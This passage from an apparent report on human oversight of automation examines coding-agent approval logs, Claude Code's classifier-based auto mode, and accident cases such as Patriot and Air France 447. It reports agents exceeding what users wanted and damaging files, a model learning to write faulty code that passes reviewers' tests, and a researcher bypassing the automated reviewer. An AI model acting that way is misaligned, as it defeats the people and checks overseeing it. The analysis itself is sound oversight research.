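Even so, the result is a reason not to treat seniority as proof of current skill. If engineers are like pilots, the value of sign-off by a senior engineer, as in the rule reported at Amazon, depends on how recently that engineer made such a change by hand. Someone with 15 years' experience who has only approved changes for the past three may review database work less well than someone with five years' experience who still repairs databases every week. American aviation and nuclear rules already require recent practice as well as a licence.

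Long experience may still matter. All 126 pilots were qualified, so the study is not evidence that a beginner with a month of recent practice could match a veteran. The experienced radiologists who resisted false AI suggestions may also have had plenty of recent practice in reading images themselves. As AI becomes routine, a reviewer may have long experience without that recent practice.

### Accountants who lost their software

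In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on their software's automated functions. They describe a loop in which reliance makes staff complacent. Staff pay less attention to what the software is doing, check its results less carefully and make less effort to maintain their own competence. Their skills fade, which gives them more reason to rely on the software.

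According to Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest*, the accountants at this firm had used the software for more than a decade, and when they no longer had it, it became clear that many had forgotten how to do some routine tasks.

The accountants' case is the clearest of these examples of people losing the ability to do a task, rather than doing it somewhat worse. It gives little evidence of how fast this happens, because nobody had tested the accountants along the way. They could have lost most of the skill in two years or gradually over ten. Anyone who joined after the software arrived may never have had the skill, which would be never-skilling rather than deskilling. The researchers also studied only one firm, and chose it because its staff had lost skills, so the case cannot show how common such losses are.

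Asking staff would not necessarily have revealed the problem sooner, because people can worry about losing a skill they still have or feel confident in one they have lost. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses in the United States worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but these figures don't show whether their skills had declined.

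### How much a workplace's own records can reveal

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular periods of work with the AI off. Hospitals can use these records to estimate the average loss of skill across a large group of doctors, but the records are much less useful for assessing a single doctor.

A hospital would need roughly 800 unaided examinations from before a fall and 800 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that one endoscopist's detection rate had dropped from 28 to 22 per cent, about the size of the Polish decline. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 each in the three months before AI, so 800 would take nearly five years, during which the patients and equipment would change too. With fewer examinations, a real change in skill is hard to distinguish from chance variation.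 One experienced Norwegian endoscopist's rate fell from 36 to 28 per cent between the first and last phases and another's rose from 14 to 28 per cent, but neither change is clear evidence of lost or gained skill.

Ordinary records are even less useful for judging how quickly performance declines. To tell a sudden drop in effort from a slow loss of knowledge, a hospital would need to measure doctors' performance repeatedly over months and record how much each doctor had practised without AI. It would also need to know what the doctors missed, which colonoscopy records leave out.

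A hospital could avoid much of this problem by testing endoscopists every few months, without AI, on recorded examinations with known growths. Every doctor would face equally difficult cases, so a change in the patients could not be mistaken for a change in skill. The booking company could do the same with planted errors. It could hide some of them in normal work, because people usually try harder when they know they are being tested.

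## Logs and interviews from people supervising AI agents

Logs show how people supervise AI agents in ordinary work, without the extra effort they make during a test, and companies that run agents collect very large numbers of them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used logs to study how people's supervision of the coding agent Claude Code changes with experience. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to fully automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for people with about 750 sessions.

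Users can also interrupt the agent during a turn, which lasts from when it starts working until it stops. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent.

### Better aim or less attention

Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise agents. A beginner who approves every command can stop a bad one at the prompt, and so rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong, perhaps with a better sense of when to do so. If so, the booking company's engineer has stopped concentrating on log commands in order to concentrate on the database.

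Complacency would also make automatic approval more common, because engineers who are tired of answering prompts have a reason to switch them off. The rise in interruptions seems to be evidence against complacency, but people interrupt for many reasons. Anthropic had its model Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. At least 19 per cent had little to do with a fault, because the user already had enough help, wanted to take the next step personally or had changed the requirements. Anthropic did not break these reasons down by how experienced the user was.

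The logs also don't show how many turns users should have interrupted. In the table below, the interruption rates come from Anthropic and the other figures are invented.

| | Turns interrupted, of 1,000 | Turns with a serious error | Errors interrupted | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New user | 50 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Experienced user with better aim | 90 | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Experienced but complacent user | 90 | 150 | 60 | 40% |

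Complacent users interrupt more often than beginners only because harder tasks produce more errors. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that its default settings pushed beginners towards manual approval. The comparison also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. A user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time the results came out in February, and such heavy users may have supervised agents differently from the start.

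Anthropic's own staff intervened less often over time, from 5.4 times a session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while their success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic interprets this fall as a good sign, and it interprets the rise in interruptions among users in general the same way. Those interpretations could both be right, but the number of interventions can't be used to detect complacency if a rise and a fall are both taken as reassuring.

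*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns, but they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 per cent of prompts. Most objections therefore came after the agent had stopped, and Anthropic's interruption rate doesn't count them. A user who objects at that point can still get a bug fixed in unfinished code, but can't prevent something the agent has already done, such as deleting a database.

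The same logs give a rough measure of what users fail to catch. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines where the agent wrote at least 99 per cent of the code that the user kept, compared with 0.15 where person and agent both wrote code and 0.12 where the person wrote all of it. Users who left the writing to the agent pushed back about as often as the others, but they kept 65 per cent of its code, compared with 56 per cent when users shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues say this higher acceptance could reflect better code or less scrutiny. The scanner's results are weak evidence for less scrutiny, because the projects may have differed in other ways and the scanner flags possible weaknesses that nobody has confirmed.

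Mitchell and colleagues suggest that companies also track how long people spend on each review, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. A reviewer who takes less and less time but approves as much as ever may be getting tired or may be getting better at the job, so a company would still need to plant errors to tell which.

### What expertise adds

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined whether people who know more about a task get better results from an agent. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise on a five-point scale from the transcript alone, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. The rating measures expertise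 in the specific task, so an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert at specifying a script for month-end accounts.

Claude also judged whether the user achieved their goal. A "verified success" also required firm evidence, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's confirmation.

| Outcome | Sessions rated novice | Sessions rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
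| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

These figures control for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user had a software job. Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate. That is encouraging for a company with junior engineers, because it suggests that a working grasp of a task is enough to get most of the benefit. But the study compares sessions at different levels and does not follow novices as they learn, so it does not show how long they take to become intermediate.

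The expertise ratings also overlap with the measure of success. A user who asks the agent to run tests seems more expert, and if the tests pass, they count as evidence of success. This could explain some of the gap in verified success. It is a weaker explanation for the gap in partial success, which required no firm evidence, although a model still judged both expertise and success from the same transcript.

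Success at a task also doesn't show that an engineer caught errors, since the agent may not have made any. An engineer might also fail to notice that a migration has assigned half the bookings to the wrong customers, then thank the agent and commit the code. Anthropic would count both the thanks and the commit as evidence of success, and it acknowledges that it cannot see what happens to the work afterwards. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers with an assistant all finished their tasks but then did worse on questions about finding bugs than those without one.

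Experts also have more to check, because each of their prompts set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice's. Users overall made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

### Plans and commands

Claude Code users object to plans much more often than to individual commands. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that they approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented.

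One likely reason is that a plan is easier to judge than a command. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted. To judge a command, they have to know what it will do to a particular system. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in products show only the raw command on a single line, which gives the user less information than a plan or a preview of file changes.

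*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains, so an engineer could read the prompt carefully and still not know how much damage the command might do.

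The gap between 39 and 3 per cent does not measure how well people judge plans or commands. Most commands are harmless, and a user who rejects a reasonable plan may simply prefer another. If half of all plans and 1 per cent of commands deserved rejection, users would be too lenient with plans and too strict with commands. Anthropic has not published how many of the rejected plans or approved commands were bad.

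Developers say they check an agent's requests more carefully when more is at stake. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 76.6 per cent said they take more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56.1 per cent said they would never give an agent full administrator rights. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete an entire C drive.

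These developers judge how consequential a decision is by the type of command. This works for an open request to wipe a drive, but it fails for the setup script and for deletions that are routine only on a test system. What people say may also differ from what they do. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, most approved a dangerous command. Even in the survey, only 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default.

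A third of the respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. This supports the complacency reading more directly than anything in Anthropic's logs, though some may have relaxed only about requests to read files, which would be sensible. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a settled preference, because it may result from fatigue.

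### Shortcuts in reviewing an agent's work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from the summer of 2025 with 17 developers, most of whom had at least seven years of programming experience. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, which does not fit well with Anthropic's account of active monitoring. But they gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they had less need to watch.

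Some people supervising AI agents put their effort into setting limits and agreeing a plan beforehand, and into reviewing the result. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also concentrated on planning so that they would have less to supervise later. They told agents what to build and what not to build, and some had several agents work on a plan because disagreements between the agents could expose gaps in it.

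Many of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and they checked the plan much more closely than the work. "I don't care what it does in between," said one. Yet developers in the same study described agents that went off on tangents or forgot important decisions hours later. Rejecting a bad plan protects users only if the agent then follows the good one. An agent with a sensible plan to clear out test data could still run a command that points to the live database.

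Developers also took passing tests as proof that code was correct, since test results are much quicker to read than code. One argued that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. That would require tests for every failure that matters. Wen and colleagues had already found that a model could learn to write faulty programs that passed all of its reviewers' tests. Other developers skimmed the agent's summaries or asked it to diagram how data moved through the program.

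The agent writes the plan, the summary and often the tests. If it has misunderstood the task, they may be consistent with one another but wrong.

Developers also trusted the agent more in areas they did not know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," the developer said, adding that every line had looked legitimate. This is the reverse of calibrated reliance, because the least knowledgeable reviewers trust the agent most. A veteran who changes language can also become a beginner again, which fits what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise.

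Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the amount of work agents produce, and some developers checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One let agents "run wild" on demonstrations, while another read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system. The interviews cannot show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so their habits may not be typical.

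Experienced users share some of these doubts about their own reviews. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 of them: 13 worried that subtle bugs would pass review, and 12 worried that they were losing their understanding of their own code.

### Handing approval to a classifier

Anthropic responded to the high approval rate by taking most of these decisions away from users. On 14 August 2026, it made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced that most of its Claude apps would follow.

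In the early version of auto mode described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code allowed low-risk actions, such as reading files and editing files within the project, without further checks. A classifier checked all other actions. It received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse could not affect its decision. When it blocked an action, the agent looked for a safer way to continue. A person had to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

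This version of the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. These rates give a d' of about 3.6, higher than Reviewer A's 2.85 in the earlier example. With only 52 cases, though, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the user as having agreed to it.

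The best argument for the change is that few users were reviewing carefully anyway. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Letting users write rules in advance may not help either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The rules participants wrote stopped fewer unauthorised actions than either automated review or approving each action.

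Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automated review. The comparison leaves out sessions that were not flagged, so it does not show which mode had the higher rate of serious harm overall. If the systems flagged 1 in 100 manual sessions and 3 in 100 automated ones, for example, serious harm would appear in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 automated ones. The comparison is also limited because users chose which mode to work in and a model graded the harm.

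Anthropic called the early version of auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that a security researcher found a way past the automated reviewer within two weeks of the change. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that an independent test of an early version found a miss rate of 81 per cent on deliberately ambiguous requests. Ordinary work contains fewer attacks and ambiguous requests than these tests, but a second opinion from a person would be most useful in those cases.

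Automated review also changes which decisions reach the operator. The engineer no longer sees a stream of mostly harmless commands, and may have to take over only when the classifier has blocked the agent three times in a row. By then the session is probably in trouble, and the engineer may not have followed what led to it. This resembles the sudden takeover Bainbridge described. An engineer who joined after the change will also have had less practice at judging commands.

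However, clicking through prompts was probably poor practice at judging an agent's actions, since users approved nearly all of them and seldom learned whether they had been right. Engineers could use the time they save to study plans or do some migrations by hand. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted automated review submit about 25 per cent more code changes, so engineers may instead be spending some of that time producing more work for people to review.

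## Accident investigations: operators who had to overrule a machine

An engineer who takes over from a blocked coding agent can usually leave it stopped while working out what it did. Missile crews, pilots and safety drivers in self-driving test cars may have a minute or less to work out what their machine is doing. After a disaster, official investigators often reconstruct what the machine displayed, what its operators could have known and how their employers had trained them.

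### Patriot missiles and two friendly aircraft

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects in the sky by radar and classifies them by computer. The crew mostly sees the computers' conclusions, displayed as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. In semi-automatic mode a person must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it, as the engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars*.

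During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at night. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) says the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming directly at them. The crew sent a coded radio signal to check whether the aircraft was friendly, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

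The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into this battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They had little chance of learning from anyone else that a friendly aircraft was overhead.

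The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, reports that the encrypted identification system had also performed very poorly in many training exercises. A crew that knew how often friendly aircraft failed to reply would have treated a missing reply as weaker evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British inquiry considered this crew fully trained, but found that their training had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraq's own weapons or false alarms. The computer's criteria were also generic, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The crew therefore lacked the knowledge needed to correct the computer's mistake.

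The inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if it had been a missile, waiting could have killed them.

After this incident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley's 2017 account, units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. In automatic mode this amounted to an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor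 used its own seeker to home in on a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it.

Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. Either way, the director misjudged how serious the order was, since it was harmless preparation in one mode but launched a missile in the other. The standby rule had added a step before launch, but the director did not realise that taking this step was the decision to fire.

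The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which the crews did not face. In 30 days of fighting, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. It also made two wrong engagements, about one for every 20,000 flights. Because enemy missiles were so rare, those two made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts. The board called for more operator involvement and control, though it cautioned that investigators often had too few data to establish exact causes.

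### Why drill did not produce judgement

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right time, after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Lack of skill was also a problem. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". But Hawley reports that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts, which means many of them probably never had those skills to begin with.

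Hawley blames the kind of training as well as the amount. Instructors concentrated on getting crews certified for duty and judged them by whether they carried out set procedures correctly. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Drill works well for setting up a launcher, which takes the same steps every time, but it is poor preparation for judging whether a track is real, because the cases that most need judgement don't fit the set procedures. Crews who practise only with correct classifications can become very fast without learning to recognise a false one.

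In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the rules say about human control.

Adding the 2003 incidents to crew training solves only part of the problem. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, warn that a rare fault becomes routine once crews have rehearsed it often enough. Crews then learn to recognise that fault, but not to question the display when something new happens. A company that plants the same few errors among its agent's commands every month would have the same problem.

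Hawley and colleagues also compared how long different organisations take to prepare people for this kind of work.

| Operator | Time before qualifying |
|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot control assistant | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller, en route centre | 28–40 months |

They cite one estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time effort, to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. At that pace, eight months of nothing but practice would provide about 1,700 hours. They also cite an estimate of 10,000 hours.

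These figures show how long organisations choose to train people, which may differ from how long people need. The American times come from conversations with specialists and include only the shortest period of on-the-job training, while the Israeli figure includes officer training and service in a unit. Hawley and colleagues do not claim that either the Israelis or the air traffic authority has found the right length, and they give no evidence on whether the Israeli crews made fewer mistakes. The longer programmes all include a lot of simulator work, repeated tests and a long apprenticeship.

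The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before Patriot fires. It also began teaching crews how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley writes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that people need several years of full-time effort just to become competent, and that the Army's personnel system made it hard to keep them in one post that long. *Patriot Wars* reports that the old kinds of error still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop course in complex firing decisions that the Army has developed for less experienced crews.

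### Air France 447: four minutes without the autopilot

Unlike the Patriot crews, who had to decide whether to trust a machine's output, the pilots of Air France flight 447 had to take over from a machine that had stopped working. This account follows the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French air-accident investigation bureau.

On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. About eight minutes after the captain left the cockpit to rest, the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

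The other co-pilot noticed within 11 seconds that they had lost their speed readings, but neither of them connected this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, so it was correct again for most of the emergency. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall.

The warning may also have misled them. It stopped when the aircraft was at such a steep angle to the airflow that the computers rejected the speed readings. When the pilot later correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Someone who did not already understand the situation could easily have concluded that pushing the nose down was a mistake.

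The captain returned about a minute and a half after the handover, when the aircraft was already falling at around 10,000 feet a minute. He had 10,988 flying hours but had not seen how the emergency began. Like Bainbridge's process operators, he needed time to work out what was happening, but he had less than three minutes.

The co-pilot who was monitoring had 6,547 flying hours, including 4,479 on this type of aircraft, and the one at the controls had 2,936, including 807 on the type. But BEA found that neither had been trained at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The autopilot does nearly all the flying at that height on long flights, so thousands of hours there had given them hardly any practice at the task they faced. In that respect this was closer to never-skilling than to deskilling, and total hours were a poor guide to readiness, as they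 were in the study of airline pilots flying by hand. BEA recommended regular exercises in manual handling, including recovery from a stall at high altitude.

### Tempe: a monitor with little to do

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving its route for the second time that night, and the automated driving system had been in control for about 19 minutes. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash.

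The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away, but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a crash was imminent, the situation was beyond the braking limits set by its designers, who had ruled out emergency braking in such cases and relied on the operator to intervene. Uber had also switched off the car maker's collision warning and emergency braking.

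The operator was looking down towards a mobile phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It ruled out fatigue and any lack of experience or knowledge of the system, so more training in how the car worked would have helped her little, though it might have helped the Patriot crews a great deal.

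The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency. They also found that Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators had contributed. The company had removed the second operator from its test cars, leaving one person to do the kind of watching task at which people's attention is known to fade. It could review recordings of its operators but rarely did. A manager who sampled them might have seen operators using their phones on trips where nothing went wrong.

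### Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* recounts that the Soviet military had shot down a civilian airliner with 269 people on board three weeks earlier, and that the country was on alert for retaliation. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. Oko soon reported four more missiles. Petrov called it a false alarm and was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the satellites' sensors.

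Petrov gave several reasons in interviews many years later. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He knew Oko was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar, which did not depend on the satellites, showed nothing. He had trained as an engineer, and thought colleagues with purely military training might have passed the warning on. He also recalled being far from certain.

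If Petrov's account is accurate, he knew what a real attack should look like, knew that the system had weaknesses and had a second source of evidence. The crew that fired on the Tornado had none of these advantages. Their training had not covered Iraq's particular missiles, the Army had taught them to trust the computer, and they had no direct data link to the rest of the air-defence network. Petrov also had minutes rather than seconds to decide, and the warning did not require him to fire anything himself.

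Petrov's reasoning could still have been wrong. Five missiles might have been an attempt to destroy the Soviet command before a larger attack, and radar could confirm a launch only once the missiles came over the horizon. People retell the story because he was right, and his memory of his reasons may have become tidier over the years. The case shows that an operator can have good grounds to overrule a machine, but not how often operators with such grounds are right.

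### Where the blame falls

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that operators can be blamed for accidents in systems over which they had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France 447.

In the Patriot case, the Army's board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it believed there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted, because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, describes a similar case. When the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy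 at first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software.

The term "moral crumple zone" fits the Tempe crash less well. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. That looks like a moral crumple zone, but she could have seen the pedestrian if she had been watching the road. In the scheme of Sterz and colleagues, the job mainly undermined her self-control, because it was so dull. The tactical director lacked epistemic access, since the meaning of the order depended on a mode that the director did not have in mind. The director is harder to hold responsible than the Tempe operator because the director had no good way of seeing the danger.

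Official investigators sometimes look beyond the operator. The British inquiry listed eight factors that contributed to the loss of the Tornado, from the computer's criteria to the planning of flight routes, and found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules. Flying's *The Final Chapter* describes almost all the events behind the Air France crash as associated with "crew training and expectations", but the BEA's 41 recommendations also covered cockpit design, certification and the oversight of airlines.

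A strike in February 2026 killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, and it is not yet clear who or what was to blame. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) cites press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir makes Maven, the AI-enabled system that helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The company says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

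Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because several teams may have worked at once and some may have reviewed targets well in advance. Only the official record could show who checked this target, what they saw and whether they had time to question it.

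### What disasters leave out

Accident investigations examine failures, so their reports include little about operators who had the same training and did well. The United States had up to 40 Patriot fire units in the war, and their crews had much the same short training. Most shot down no friendly aircraft. Short training may have raised the risk for all of them, but it cannot by itself explain why some crews shot down friendly aircraft. Other Airbus crews had also lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude and kept control of the aircraft.

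Accident reports can also make doubt seem safer than it is. Suppose a system gives 1,000 warnings, of which 990 are true and ten are false. An operator who believes them all makes ten mistakes, all from misplaced trust. A more sceptical operator who rejects half of the false warnings and 2 per cent of the true ones makes five mistakes from misplaced trust and about 20 from misplaced doubt. Someone who read only the first operator's accident reports would recommend more scepticism, which here would raise mistakes from ten to about 25. The Patriot crews who fired at real missiles were right to trust the system, and a crew that hesitated might have let one through.

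Realistic tests could avoid both problems, since testers can show every crew the same mixture of true and false tracks and record successes as well as failures. According to Hawley, the Army lost some of this evidence in a 2006 test of new Patriot software. Errors like those of 2003 were still far too common, but the crews had arrived without reaching their training goals, so nobody could tell how much of the trouble came from the software and how much from the crews. The planners also rewrote many test events to work around the crews' limitations, which removed some situations that would have shown whether crews could overrule the machine.

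## Licences, competence tests and legal duties

The Army learned little from its 2006 Patriot test because it did not know beforehand what the crews could do. An employer has the same problem when it relies on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. A two-year-old certificate or ten years' experience does not show that the booking company's engineer can still catch them, because skills fade. A year without an incident does not show it either, because if one command in 10,000 is faulty, about one engineer in three will see no faulty command in a year.

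We would have better reason to trust an engineer who had recently done the work without the agent, or recently passed a test of it. American rules require both of reactor operators. The EU AI Act requires overseers to be competent but does not specify recent practice or a test.

### Reactor operators and airline pilots

The US federal regulation *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses* (eCFR) requires reactor operators to work in that role for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep their licences active. That is 56 or 60 hours a quarter, or between four and five hours a week. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before they can return, including a full tour of the plant and every shift-handover procedure. For reactors that don't generate power, such as research reactors, the minimum is four hours a quarter, with six supervised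 hours to return.

An operator could spend those shifts watching a plant that runs itself, so hours alone are weak evidence of skill. Operators must therefore also pass an operating test every year, and renewal of their licence depends on it (eCFR). The test draws on skills such as reading alarms, taking the right remedial action and controlling the plant in abnormal and emergency conditions (eCFR). Operators also practise a list of control exercises, some every year and the rest every two years, and may use a simulator for exercises not done at the plant (FindLaw's copy of the rule). The plant's owner must keep testing the simulator and correct any differences from the real plant (eCFR). A company that trains engineers on a copy of its database would likewise need to check that the copy still behaves like the live one.

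The plant's owner normally gives these tests, under a programme that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves. Until 1994, operators also had to pass a Commission examination during each six-year licence (Federal Register, 1994). The Commission can still examine operators, but it now leaves most testing to employers, who have an interest in their staff passing.

US airline pilots may not serve on a type of aircraft unless they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type in the previous 90 days. They also take regular proficiency checks. A pilot can satisfy the 90-day rule and still leave nearly everything between takeoff and landing to the autopilot. The co-pilots of Air France 447 lacked practice in flying by hand at high altitude, which the rule would not have given them.

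Gan and Gan recount how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried to get pilots to practise manual flying more. In January 2013 it reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and ordinary flights. A working group of government and industry experts made a similar recommendation that September. In 2016 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots who use automation stay proficient at manual flying, and was poorly placed to determine how often they flew manually. The FAA therefore could not tell whether its advice had worked. A company that encourages its engineers to do some migrations by hand will have the same difficulty unless it records how many they do.

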